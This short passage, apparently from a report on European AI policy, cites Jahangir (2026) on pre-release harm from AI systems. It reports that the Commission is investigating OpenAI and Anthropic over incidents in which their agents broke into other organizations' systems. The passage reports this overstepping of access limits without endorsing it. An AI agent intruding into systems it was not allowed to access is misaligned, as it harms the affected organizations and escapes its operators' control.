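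Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes harm that AI systems cause before commercial release as a central issue in the debate. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems.
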